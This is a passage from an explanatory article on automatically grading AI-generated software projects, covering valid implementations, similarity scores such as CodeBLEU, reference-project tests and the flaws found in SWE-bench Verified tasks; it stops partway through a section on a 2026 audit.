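# Grading whole software projects automatically when many different implementations are correct

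## What is graded, and why many different programs can be right

A project-level benchmark measures how well an AI system can write a whole piece of software, a task researchers call project-level code generation. The system receives a description of what the program must do, called the *requirements*, and delivers the complete, runnable program, usually as several files that have to work together. A grader, normally automatic, then decides whether the program meets the requirements.

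Software requirements can usually be met by more than one program. Two teams given the same brief would produce different code, screens and wording, and both could meet the requirements. This makes grading difficult, because a grader built around one finished program can fail other correct ones, and loosening it enough to accept every correct program tends to let some incorrect ones through.

### From one function to a whole program

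Older benchmarks mostly avoided the problem by asking for very little code. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from 2021, gives the system a function's name, its arguments and a short description of what it should return, and the system writes the body. *ProjectEval* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 11.5 lines per answer and 7.7 tests per problem. The tests call the function by the name given in the problem and compare the value it returns with the expected one, so it doesn't matter whether the body uses a loop or a library call.

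Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for the larger task. It has 20 projects, a mix of websites and console programs, and the finished answers average about 400 lines. The system gets one of three inputs: a sentence or two naming the goal, a checklist of what the program should be able to do, or a skeleton, which is the finished program with comments in place of the working parts. A skeleton fixes the files and most of the names in advance, so it leaves the system much less freedom than a sentence or two, which fixes almost nothing.

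Other benchmarks use larger projects. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) took 50 recent projects from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and had systems write a full repository from a requirements document. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), systems must rebuild 200 programs with a median size of 8,635 lines in 50 files. At that scale the system under test is nearly always a coding agent, a language model that writes files, runs commands and corrects its own work over many steps.

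Almost every such task has a *reference solution*, a program known to meet the requirements (papers also call it a "canonical" or "gold" solution). Its most basic use is to show that the task is possible and that a correct program can pass the tests. Liu and colleagues' grader, for instance, gives their reference answers full marks. The reference can also supply the expected results. When one of their projects has to produce a spreadsheet, the test compares the new file with the reference solution's file. Some graders compare the submitted code with the reference code. *Reference-based grading* is any scoring that depends on a reference solution's text, its tests or its behaviour.

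It matters whether the program or its description came first. Liu and colleagues started with short descriptions and derived the checklist, the tests and the reference from them. Zeng and colleagues started with finished packages, had a language model draft the requirements from the source code and the readme file, and then corrected the draft by hand. Their tests therefore existed before the requirements. A summary of a whole package leaves things out, and a test may well depend on something it omits.

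Most benchmarks use *hidden tests*, which the system never sees while it works. The benchmarks report either a test pass rate (the share of a task's tests that pass) or an all-or-nothing verdict on the task. These two measures can differ widely, for reasons explained below with the arithmetic of names.

### One to-do list, three programs

Suppose three developers each build a web application for a personal to-do list from the same requirements. The user must be able to add an item, mark it as done, delete it, and show only open items, and the list must survive a page reload. One developer uses React, a JavaScript library for interactive pages. Another uses Django, a Python framework that assembles pages on a server. The third uses only plain JavaScript.

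| | React version | Django version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | a dozen small components | data model, request handlers, page templates | one HTML file |
| Where the items live | the browser's own storage | a database on the server | the browser's own storage |
| Address of the open items | `/#/active` | `/tasks/open/` | `/?show=open` |
| Button that adds an item | "Add" | "Save task" | "+" |
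| User submits an empty title | nothing happens | message: "Enter a title" | button stays grey until there is text |

Many different programs can meet the same requirements. Any program that does so is called a *valid implementation*, however its author built it.

The example is invented, but TasteJS's *TodoMVC* is a well-known real counterpart. It is a public collection of the same to-do application built in most of the popular JavaScript frameworks, which developers use to compare the frameworks. Its page also offers a prompt for having a coding agent build another version. To keep the versions comparable, TodoMVC's *app spec* fixes the addresses (`#/active` and `#/completed`), the wording of the counter ("2 items left") and the name under which the browser stores the list, all of which the three invented developers were free to choose. The spec only recommends a file structure, and the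 framework's own best practice takes precedence.

### What a user can see, and what a user cannot

The rows of the table fall into two groups. Files and storage are *internal variation*, which someone using the application would never notice. Programming language, architecture and function names also belong to this group. Addresses, button labels and the treatment of an empty title are *visible variation*, as are output formats and all the cases that the requirements leave open.

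Different graders wrongly penalize different kinds of variation. A similarity score measures how closely the delivered code resembles the reference, so internal variation lowers it, and the React and Django versions share almost no text. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 178 code benchmarks, argues that this sort of static comparison cannot reliably verify that code works. The reference project's own tests often have the same weakness, since many of them call functions inside the program. If the Django version is the reference, its tests start by loading Python modules that do not exist in the React version, so they fail before checking anything about to-do lists. Zeng and colleagues found the same problem with their Python packages, where the original test suite can be directly unusable when a system picks its own architecture.

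A *behavioural test* checks only what an observer can see from outside the running program, so internal differences between programs don't affect its result, but visible ones can. A browser test that opens `/tasks/open/` and looks for a button marked "Save task" will fail two of the three applications above, although both are correct. A grader that runs the reference program next to the new one and compares their output character by character has the same problem. A *model judge*, a language model that decides whether code or a running program meets a requirement, doesn't need a fixed label and can accept a button marked "+" as equivalent to one marked "Save task". However, it also makes mistakes, and they are harder to predict.

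Which of the two groups a detail belongs to depends on who uses the program. Function names are internal to a web application, but the users of a Python package are programmers who type its function names, so changing one breaks their code. A program's *interface* is the names, addresses, commands and formats through which tests or users reach it. The markup of a web page falls between the two groups, because a person hardly notices it but a browser test relies on it to find things. *Quickstrom* (2022), which tests web applications by clicking through them at random, tested 43 of the TodoMVC versions. It left out another because that version's markup did not match the paper's specification, a mismatch that did not show whether the to-do list worked.

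### Valid programs and accepted programs

A little notation helps to keep two questions apart. Let $R$ be the requirements and $V$ the set of all programs that meet them. Let $A$ be the set of programs that a given grader accepts. A perfect grader would have $A = V$. Real ones miss in two directions:

- A *false rejection* is a program in $V$ but not in $A$: valid, and failed anyway.
- A *false acceptance* is a program in $A$ but not in $V$: it passes and does not meet the requirements.

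A grader can easily avoid accepting bad programs if it doesn't matter how many valid ones it rejects. For example, it could accept only exact copies of a good reference program, which would reject every other valid program. A grader that accepts everything never rejects a valid program, but it also accepts every bad one.

Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, makes the same distinction in a different notation, with one relation for a program that satisfies its requirements, contracts and interfaces and another for a program that passes an external check. Di Santi then had a model write the same access-control program ten times from scratch, using one frozen specification, in LLVM IR, a low-level code that compilers use on the way to machine code. All ten programs passed the same checker, which included 1,000 randomly generated requests. The specification fixed everything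 visible: the format of requests and answers, the policy table, and which rule wins when two conflict. This allowed one checker to grade all ten programs. Di Santi notes that the result shows agreement under the checks and does not prove the programs correct. The program is also small and only answers allow or deny, whereas a to-do list leaves much more open.

How often a grader makes each kind of error depends on the programs it has to grade. The false rejection rate is a share of the valid programs submitted, so when hardly any are valid, false rejections barely affect the score. Suppose a grader fails one valid program in five. If 5 of 100 submissions are valid, it wrongly fails one. If 80 are valid, it wrongly fails 16, and the benchmark score is 64 instead of 80. As systems improve and submit more valid programs, the same flaw can distort the score much more.

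So far we have assumed that $V$ has a sharp boundary, but it doesn't when the requirements are written in ordinary English. The Quickstrom researchers found this when they turned the TodoMVC specification into 300 lines of formal rules. The English text doesn't specify which filter should be active after the user deletes the last item, so they left that case open. It also doesn't specify what happens to half-typed text when the user switches filters. They assumed that the text should stay, which they call a reasonable assumption.

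Of the 43 versions, 23 passed, including programs written in Kotlin, Scala and OCaml as well as JavaScript. The other 20 failed, mostly because of what look like plain bugs, such as a counter with the wrong plural. One version briefly emptied the list whenever the user added an item, and the researchers marked that failure as dubious because the English text doesn't forbid it. The most common fault, found in four versions, was that half-typed text vanished when the user changed the filter or removed the last item. The researchers count this as a programming mistake, and most users would probably agree. But any failure caused by changing the filter depends on the assumption the researchers added, so a strict reader of the English text could call it a false rejection.

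### Where the right answer comes from

Every test needs something to do to the program and a way to tell whether the result is right, which is called the *test oracle*. For the to-do list, a test might add "buy milk", tick it off, and check the counter. But the requirements above don't include a counter, so they don't specify what it should show. Whoever writes the test has to get the expected result from somewhere, and the general difficulty of doing so is known as the test oracle problem.

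A common way to grade a program is to compare its behavior with the recorded behavior of a reference solution. This works well when the whole job is to imitate the reference. *WFDB-x* (2026) rebuilt a C software package in seven programming languages and used the original C library as the oracle, with 9,353 assertion statements in the unit tests as well as randomly generated inputs. The method fails for the to-do list because the reference is only one of many correct programs, and the recording includes its accidental features along with the essential ones.

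Another approach is to check relations between results instead of exact values. For example, adding an item and then deleting it should leave the list unchanged. This holds for all three versions, whatever their buttons are called and however their pages look. Such checks are weaker, however: an application that ignores every click would pass this one.

Even with a perfect source of expected results, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. If one could, then for any program M we could write a program Q that runs M to the end, discards the result, and then acts exactly like the Django to-do list. Q would be a slow-starting to-do list if M eventually stops, and would never show a page if M runs forever. Comparing Q with the Django version would therefore reveal whether M ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for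 every program.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behavior, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. "Meets the requirements for the to-do list" is such a property.

The theorem is only about procedures that would work for all programs. People can still prove particular programs correct, and because real computers have finite memory and real graders have time limits, one could in principle test everything. In practice there are too many cases. A single input field holding a title of 20 lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 600 trillion years. Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs. The WFDB-x developers accordingly say only that their versions match the C original on the tested cases, apart from some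 documented departures.

If the oracle is correct, a failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that were not tried. If the oracle checks for something the requirements don't include, a correct program can fail.

A verifier that checks programs against a formal specification can also reject correct programs if the specification is too narrow. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, includes sample programs labeled with the verdict each should receive. Some are correct programs that differ from the reference only in style, with statements in another order or a different algorithm for the same function. If the verifier rejects one of these, the specification is at fault. *SWE-Proof* acknowledges that it supports claims about infinitely many programs with a finite set of examples.

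### Ten names nobody wrote down

Undecidability limits grading in principle, but in practice false rejections usually happen because a test uses a name that the requirements never mention.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the tests for a project rely on ten such names, perhaps page addresses, button labels and a file name, and that a capable system matches each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten match is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To match all ten even half the time, the system would need about a 93% chance on each.

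A figure of 0.8 is far too high for free choices by human programmers. In the experiments of *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), developers read descriptions of programming situations and named the variables and functions. The chance that two developers both pick a particular name is the square of that name's share, so the researchers added up these squares to estimate the chance that two developers would pick the same name. If half of all developers would choose `add_item` and the rest split evenly between two other names, the chance is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 37.5%.

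The actual results were much lower, with a median of 6.9% across the original questions. A follow-up, *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021), found 4.9%, and *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) found 6.0%. The 2021 study counted an abbreviation or a different word order as a different name, which is harsh on people but is what a test would do.

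Those figures do not transfer directly to benchmarks. Some names are close to conventional (a login page tends to be at `/login`), and language models trained on the same public code may choose the conventional name, and agree with each other, more often than a group of developers would. Names are also often related, so a system that has guessed one is more likely to guess the next, and assuming that the guesses are independent underestimates its chance of getting them all right. The probability of a match surely varies from name to name. Liu and colleagues treat variable names, function names and output file names as unpredictable when they design their tests.

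How much a missed name lowers the score depends on the scoring method. If each of ten tests relied on a different name, the average test pass rate in the illustration would be 80%, but only 11% of the programs would pass outright. If every test had to go through the same address first, one wrong guess would reduce the score to zero. Something similar happens in ProjectEval, where some test cases form chains and the later ones cannot pass once an earlier one has failed.

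### How far the solutions drift from the originals

Differences between valid programs would matter less if AI systems tended to write something close to the human original. Yang and colleagues have measured whether they do. The systems they tested work from a compiled program and its documentation, without the source code, and may use any programming language.

In 1,800 runs, nine models wrote the solution in the original project's language exactly half the time. They chose Python most often, in 36% of runs, although almost all the originals are in Rust, Go or C/C++. They kept Go projects in Go 70% of the time, but kept Rust and C/C++ projects in their original language less than half the time.

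To compare structure, the researchers kept only the runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, which left 207 runs on 88 tasks. The median solution had 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the original. Folders were nested less deeply than in the original in 67% of the runs and more deeply in only 2%. The models also wrote fewer, longer functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a median of 44 functions, compared with 182 in the originals, and its functions were about one and a half times as long. GPT 5.4 wrote about a tenth as many functions as the originals had.

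Missing functionality probably explains some of that gap. A program that passes 75% of the tests may lack a quarter of what the original does, which would make it shorter. The 207 runs also lean towards smaller tasks. The originals for these runs have a median length of 3,068 lines, against 8,635 in the benchmark as a whole. So the line counts overstate how much more compact an equivalent program would be. Missing features are less likely to explain the flat folders, and they cannot explain the change of language.

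A clearer example came a few days after the paper. Lieret (2026), one of its two lead authors, reported that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve one of the tasks completely, and that it had done so at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

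## Scoring by similarity to the reference code

GPT-5.5 completed the same ProgramBench task with two programs, one in C and one in Python, so at most one of them can be in the language of the original. A grader that scored them by their similarity to the original's code would give two equally successful programs very different marks. Benchmark builders still use similarity scores because nobody has to write tests, install a project's dependencies or run potentially harmful code written by a model.

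Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced CodeBLEU, the best known of these scores, to improve on the two usual ways of comparing a program with a reference. Exact match fails every program that isn't identical to the reference. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share and ignores the structure of code. Ren and colleagues considered it impractical to compare the programs by running them on the same inputs, because every language needs its own compiler and setup.

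### The four parts of CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

- $\text{BLEU}$ splits both programs into tokens (names, symbols and keywords) and measures how many of the new program's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the reference. If the new program is shorter than the reference, a penalty lowers the result.
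- $\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}$ does the same for single tokens only, and keywords such as `int` and `return` count five times as much as other tokens.
- $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares syntax trees. A parser turns each program into a tree, in which a loop might contain an assignment and the assignment a sum. After removing the leaves, which hold the names, one computes the share of the reference's sub-trees that also appear in the new program.
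- $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. All variables first receive neutral names in order of appearance. The score is the share of the reference's links between variables that the new program also has.

Ren and colleagues work through two small examples with all four weights at 0.25. In one, the new method has the wrong return type, uses a variable before declaring it and lacks a closing brace, so it would not compile. Its four scores are 75.43, 74.91, 61.90 (13 of 21 sub-trees) and 66.67 (two of three data-flow links), which average 69.73. In the other, the new method is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. It gets 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100, an average of 88.04, although Ren and colleagues say that a human expert would give it 100. (A figure caption in the same paper puts the total at 83.97.)

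The order is right, but the numbers are hard to read as grades, since a method that doesn't compile gets almost 70. The data-flow part is meant to catch subtler mistakes, such as Ren and colleagues' example of a function that should compute a mean but returns the wrong variable. That function has a BLEU score of 95.47 and a syntax-tree match of 100. If its keyword-weighted score is about as high as its BLEU score, its data-flow match would have to be below about 61 for its total to fall below the 88.04 of the correct, renamed method. One wrong return statement may well not lower the match that far.

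To check CodeBLEU against human opinion, Ren and colleagues had ten people rate model outputs from 1 to 5 on three tasks: writing Java methods, translating Java to C#, and repairing buggy Java. CodeBLEU agreed with the ratings better than BLEU or exact match did. The outputs were single functions written by systems from 2020 or earlier, and many were probably badly broken. Similarity is better at telling broken code from nearly correct code than at telling nearly correct code from correct code.

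### Pairing the parts of two projects

CodeBLEU compares one piece of code with another, so using it on a whole project first requires working out which file in the new project corresponds to which file in the reference. For ProjectEval, Liu and colleagues compute the similarity between the parts of the two projects, then use the 1987 Jonker-Volgenant algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

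A small case can be done by hand. Suppose the reference is the Django to-do list, and another Django version splits the work a little differently. The similarities in this table are invented:

| Reference file | `store.py` | `pages.py` | `routes.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `models.py` (the data) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| `views.py` (request handlers) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| `urls.py` (page addresses) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

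Always taking the highest remaining number gives a poor result. It pairs `views.py` with `store.py` (0.80) and `urls.py` with `routes.py` (0.50), which leaves `models.py` with `pages.py` (0.20), for a total of 1.50.

The algorithm can instead add the reference files one at a time and check at each step whether changing an earlier pair would raise the total similarity. It first pairs `views.py` with `store.py`. Pairing `models.py` with the unused `pages.py` would then give a total of 1.00. Pairing `models.py` with `store.py` and moving `views.py` to `pages.py` gives 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30, so the algorithm does that. It then pairs `urls.py` with `routes.py`, which brings the total to 1.80. None of the other five possible pairings gets above 1.50. Averaged over three files, the project's similarity is 0.60. With ten files on each side there are more than 3.6 million possible pairings, and the algorithm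 finds the best one without listing them.

Pairing files one to one works well only if both projects divide the work into similar pieces. If the second developer had put everything into one file, only one pair would be possible. Even if that pair had a similarity of 0.80, the average over the three reference files would be 0.27.

BLEU also penalizes a program for being shorter than the reference. It multiplies the score by $e^{1-r/c}$, where $r$ is the length of the reference in tokens and $c$ that of the new program. In the ProgramBench comparison described above, the median original had about 2.6 times as many lines as the median solution. If tokens grow in proportion to lines, the factor for a program that much shorter than the original is about 0.2, so it would score only about 20 out of 100 even if it consisted entirely of phrases from the original.

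*CodeS* (2024) introduced the task of turning a written description into a complete code repository, along with SketchEval, a benchmark of 19 real repositories. Its score, SketchBLEU, is another extension of CodeBLEU that applies the same four kinds of comparison to the whole repository.

### Errors in both directions

Renaming a variable lowered the score by 12 points in Ren and colleagues' example, and the loss can be larger in shorter pieces of code. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from an existing benchmark, RepoBench. In one, the task is to keep only the valid paths in a list of images. The model's answer does exactly the same thing as the reference, but one calls the loop variable `ip` and the other `image_path`. CodeBLEU gives the answer 58.06. In the other example, the code creates a layer of a neural network, and the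 model's answer has one wrong number, 176 where 64 should be or the reverse. CodeBLEU gives this incorrect answer a higher score, 76.86.

Edit similarity, which measures how many characters would have to change, gives 85 for the correct answer and 98 for the wrong one. The loop variable occurs three times in a short statement, and each occurrence breaks the runs of tokens around it, whereas the wrong number occurs once. Liang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples show that such reversals happen, but not how often.

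ProjectEval has a similar problem with addresses and labels. After finishing its project, a system reports the details that the tests need, such as the address of a page. Besides running the tests, Liu and colleagues score how close these values are to the reference's values by edit distance. For the to-do list, the Django version shows the open items at `/tasks/open/` and the plain JavaScript version at `/?show=open`. Turning one into the other takes seven single-character edits, so if the Django version is the reference, the plain version's address is only about 42% similar, even though it is correct for that program. Liu and colleagues list among their benchmark's limitations that the reference may not be the only answer, so a value that is correct for the submitted code can lose points. The test pass rate is unaffected because the tests use the system's own values.

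### Projects that look right and fail

Liu and colleagues report both similarity and test pass rates, so readers can check whether the two are correlated. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. The table shows the results when the system received only a short prompt and when it received the skeleton.

| Model | Similarity, short prompt | Similarity, skeleton | Tests passed, short prompt | Tests passed, skeleton |
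|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.18 | 53.01 | 16.06% | 10.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.97 | 46.51 | 5.28% | 8.24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.39 | 41.89 | 3.52% | 7.75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.27 | 34.19 | 1.97% | 5.28% |

With the skeleton, GPT-4o's code became much more similar to the reference but passed fewer tests. The other three models improved on both measures, so GPT-4o's result doesn't mean that the two generally move in opposite directions. But the gains in similarity are far out of proportion to the gains in working software. Some of the increase is automatic because Liu and colleagues made the skeleton from the reference, so a model that fills it in already has the reference's files, names and layout before it writes any working code.

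They found another mismatch between similarity and pass rate when models worked in stages, writing a checklist first, then a skeleton, then the code. For GPT-4o starting from the short prompt, working in stages left similarity almost unchanged (36.37, against 35.18 when it wrote the code directly) but roughly halved the pass rate, from 16.06% to 8.52%. In one project, the code written in stages had the better structure, but the whole project failed because GPT-4o had not filled in a path.

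The Django to-do list shows how this can happen. One short line in `urls.py` connects the main page's address to the function that builds the page. If the path in that line is missing or wrong, the page never opens, and every test that starts there fails, including those for adding, completing and deleting items. In a project of 400 lines, the average for ProjectEval's reference answers, the mistake affects 0.25% of the text. Similarity hardly changes, while the pass rate can drop to almost nothing. Models in these experiments also often left out `manage.py`, the small file developers use to start a Django project.

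Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger projects. Their benchmark, CodeProjectEval, has 18 real Python repositories with an average of 2,389 lines and a total of 3,348 tests. They ran three systems that build projects in stages, each with two underlying models, and computed SketchBLEU alongside the number of tests passed:

| System | Underlying model | Mean SketchBLEU | Tests passed, of 3,348 |
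|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS | DeepSeek-V3 | 69.82 | 0 |
| CodeS | GPT-4o | 67.16 | 5 |
| MetaGPT | DeepSeek-V3 | 91.12 | 35 |
| MetaGPT | GPT-4o | 91.54 | 28 |
| ProjectGen | DeepSeek-V3 | 92.20 | 160 |
| ProjectGen | GPT-4o | 92.11 | 310 |

A system that passed no tests averaged almost 70 points. Differences at the top of the scale are even harder to interpret. For `pyjwt`, a library for login tokens, the GPT-4o version of MetaGPT scored 95.77 and passed none of the 294 tests, while the GPT-4o version of ProjectGen scored 96.28 and passed 285. The highest score for any project was 96.46, for ProjectGen's version of the simulation library `simpy`, which passed none of its 149 tests.

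The scores are probably this high because Zhao and colleagues gave the systems more than a requirements document. They also supplied class diagrams generated from the original code, the original directory tree and a description of each file, so the input already contained much of what SketchBLEU compares. Zhao and colleagues also examined the errors in the projects that ProjectGen produced with DeepSeek-V3 on this benchmark. Most were import errors, in which Python cannot find a file or function that another file imports. These errors resemble the missing path described earlier, and they often stop a test before it reaches the program's logic.

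The tests could explain some of the low numbers, because they came with the original repositories and such tests can fail valid programs. They explain much less of CodeS's result, because its projects often didn't compile. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the high similarity scores might mean small changes would be enough to make many of these projects work, but they add that making such changes is still very hard in most cases.

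### Ranking systems by similarity

Similarity scores may still rank systems correctly, even when they mean little by themselves. In the CodeProjectEval table, ProjectGen comes first on both similarity and tests with either model, followed by MetaGPT and then CodeS. But on ten smaller projects that Zhao and colleagues also used, MetaGPT scored slightly higher than ProjectGen on similarity with both models, while ProjectGen passed more tests (52 against 33 with DeepSeek-V3, and 47 against 41 with GPT-4o).

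The best evidence for ranking by similarity comes from *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *CodeTeam* compared seven ways of organizing a model's work, from a single pass to a team of agents with separate roles, all using Qwen3.8-27B. It measured similarity on SketchEval's 19 repositories and test pass rates on the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench, which runs the original projects' test suites.

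| Workflow | Similarity (SketchEval) | Tests passed (NL2Repo-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTeam | 53.88 | 48.24% |
| DeepSeek-style adapter | 52.61 | 46.57% |
| CodeS | 50.04 | 43.25% |
| MetaGPT | 48.51 | 40.74% |
| ChatDev | 47.62 | 39.49% |
| AutoGPT | 46.83 | 38.92% |
| Single pass | 42.88 | 33.34% |

The order is identical. Wang and colleagues also changed individual features of CodeTeam to see what each contributed. Similarity and pass rate moved in the same direction for all eight changes where they measured both. Switching off the loop that tests and repairs the code had the largest effect, lowering similarity by 4.58 points and the pass rate by 7.17 percentage points. Of the eight changes, only this one had a statistically significant effect on the pass rate after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

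This is reasonable support for using similarity to compare versions of one system. It is weaker evidence for scoring individual projects, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks and only the averages agree. All seven workflows also used one model, which probably gave their code a similar style. Similarity could easily rank two different models in the wrong order if one happened to write in a style closer to the reference code.

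The ranking also doesn't measure whether any project is finished. Each workflow made 520 attempts on NL2Repo-Bench, and no attempt passed all the tests for its task. Similarity scores also can't be compared across benchmarks. CodeS averaged 50 here and almost 70 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3. The projects and models were different, and so was the input, since the systems got only a requirements document for SketchEval, without class diagrams or a directory tree.

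### Comparing designs instead of code

Names and coding style matter less when comparing the designs of two systems. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2ABench, a benchmark that makes this comparison. For each of 68 projects, a model reads the requirements and draws a diagram of the system's components and their connections. A language model then matches these components to those in a reference diagram. It can match one component to several, or several to one, so a design that merges two parts doesn't lose points as it would under one-to-one matching.

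Components were fairly easy to match. Depending on the system, the usable diagrams covered between 67% and 85% of the reference's components on average. Connections were much harder, and the best system scored only 0.18 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and surplus ones. Li and colleagues examined 233 of the missing connections by hand and found that the requirements did not imply 65 of them (27.9%), so no reader of the requirements could have been expected to draw those.

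The other 168 followed at least partly from the requirements. When Li and colleagues counted only the connections that follow directly, the overall score rose only to about 0.11. So the reference's extra detail explains part of the gap, but the models' mistakes seem to explain more.

A model judge also gave its highest ratings to different diagrams from the ones that best matched the reference. Qwen3-Coder in the OpenHands agent scored best on connections and overall resemblance. The judge rated GPT-5 with a plain prompt higher on completeness (3.87 against 2.97 out of 5), faithfulness to the requirements, soundness of the design and traceability. The judge was also a GPT model and may have favored GPT-5. Human reviewers who scored a sample of the diagrams were within one point of the judge about 73% of the time, which is only moderate agreement on a five-point scale.

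### Diagnosis and other uses

Li and colleagues use the reference mainly to find where a generated design differs from it, and leave quality to the judge. Of the about 61,000 differences they counted across all the usable diagrams, 39% were connections that the reference doesn't have, 30% were extra components, and only 4% were matched components in the wrong layer. Developers can learn from this that models add extra parts more often than they misplace matching ones. Li and colleagues call the additions hallucinations, which goes too far in some cases, since a component missing from the reference may still be a sensible choice.

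ProjectEval's similarity scores are useful in the same way, because Liu and colleagues compute one for each stage of the work. Phi-4, a small open model, scored 41.92 for its checklist, 3.74 for the skeleton it wrote next and 1.71 for the code. These scores show that it could list what a program should do but not turn the list into a structure, whereas its 0.14% pass rate in that setting shows only that it failed.

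Wang and colleagues favor similarity scoring mainly because it takes fewer resources than running tests while a system is still changing quickly. The saving in computing time may be small, since a median CodeTeam attempt took 30 node-hours to generate and no NL2Repo-Bench task uses more than 80 tests. Avoiding the work of setting up an environment in which each project's tests can run is probably the larger saving. They also used similarity to check whether the library of 1,240 public repositories that their full system consults contained the benchmark's own projects, which would give the system an unfair advantage. They made 200 test searches for anything above a fixed similarity threshold and found no suspicious overlap.

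## Running the reference project's own tests

When a benchmark takes its projects from public repositories, the original developers have usually written tests that a grader can run against the new program instead of comparing code. But developers write tests to keep their own program from breaking, and have no reason to allow for a second program that does the same job differently.

Suppose the developer of the Django to-do list has written a test for deleting an item. The test imports the class `Item` from `models.py`, calls a helper function named `remove_item`, and checks that the item's `deleted_at` column in the database contains a date. Three other developers write versions in which clicking "delete" also makes the item disappear, but all three versions fail the test. The first puts the data in `store.py`, so the import fails. The second names the helper `delete_item`, so the call fails.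 The third uses the same names but erases the row instead of dating it, so the final check fails.

### Tests written for one fix

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark with smaller tasks than the ones described so far. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request, for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the developers resolved it, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The hidden tests come from the developers' pull request, the set of code changes and tests that resolved the issue. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. The others pass on both and check that nothing else has broken. A patch must pass all of them.

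OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` argument. Making the argument work would fix this, but the developers decided to phase it out, and their test requires a warning with exact wording that names versions 0.22 and 0.24. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the system being tested never sees.

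Other tests check a program's internal state when they could check its output. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task to restore the HTML attribute `maxlength` to a login form's username field. The test inspects the object behind the field and requires the integer 255, so a patch that stores the string '255' fails even though it produces the same HTML.

### The pylint and SymPy cases

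The best-known example of a missing name comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user reported that pyreverse, pylint's tool for drawing class diagrams, ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The user asked for diagrams with entries such as `a : String`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) traces what happens to patches for this issue. The developers' fix added a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions, and their test file imports it near the top, together with two other functions from `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`.

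Python executes that import before it gets to any test. If a patch reads the type hints correctly inside an existing function, or in a new one called `read_hint`, Python finds no `get_annotation` and stops with an import error, so none of the tests in the file run. A patch that produces perfect diagrams therefore gets the same result from this file as a patch that does nothing. SWE-bench's construction rule doesn't catch the problem, because these tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix.

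In the SymPy case, the tests cover more work than the task describes. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for a number $x$ such that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, the function misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. For example, with $a = 17 \cdot 17$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$, both $0^5$ and $a$ leave the remainder 0. Adding a small check would fix this.

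But the pull request resolved three issues about `nthroot_mod`, and its tests cover all three. One change made the function handle values of $p$ that are not prime, which takes considerably more work. For example, to solve $x^2 \equiv 4 \pmod{15}$, one can solve it modulo 3 and modulo 5 and combine the answers to get 2, 7, 8 and 13. The task text mentions none of this. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

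Other tasks have problems similar to the SymPy task's. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) compared all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark, with the pull requests behind them. In 12 tasks, the pull request resolved several issues but the task stated only one. In another 14, the developers' fix introduced new bugs that needed a later correction, so the tests may count faulty behavior as correct.

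### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude such tasks. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each one. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. One reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, a rule OpenAI itself considered probably overzealous. Even so, the pylint and SymPy tasks are among the 500 that remained.

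By early 2026 the best scores on Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

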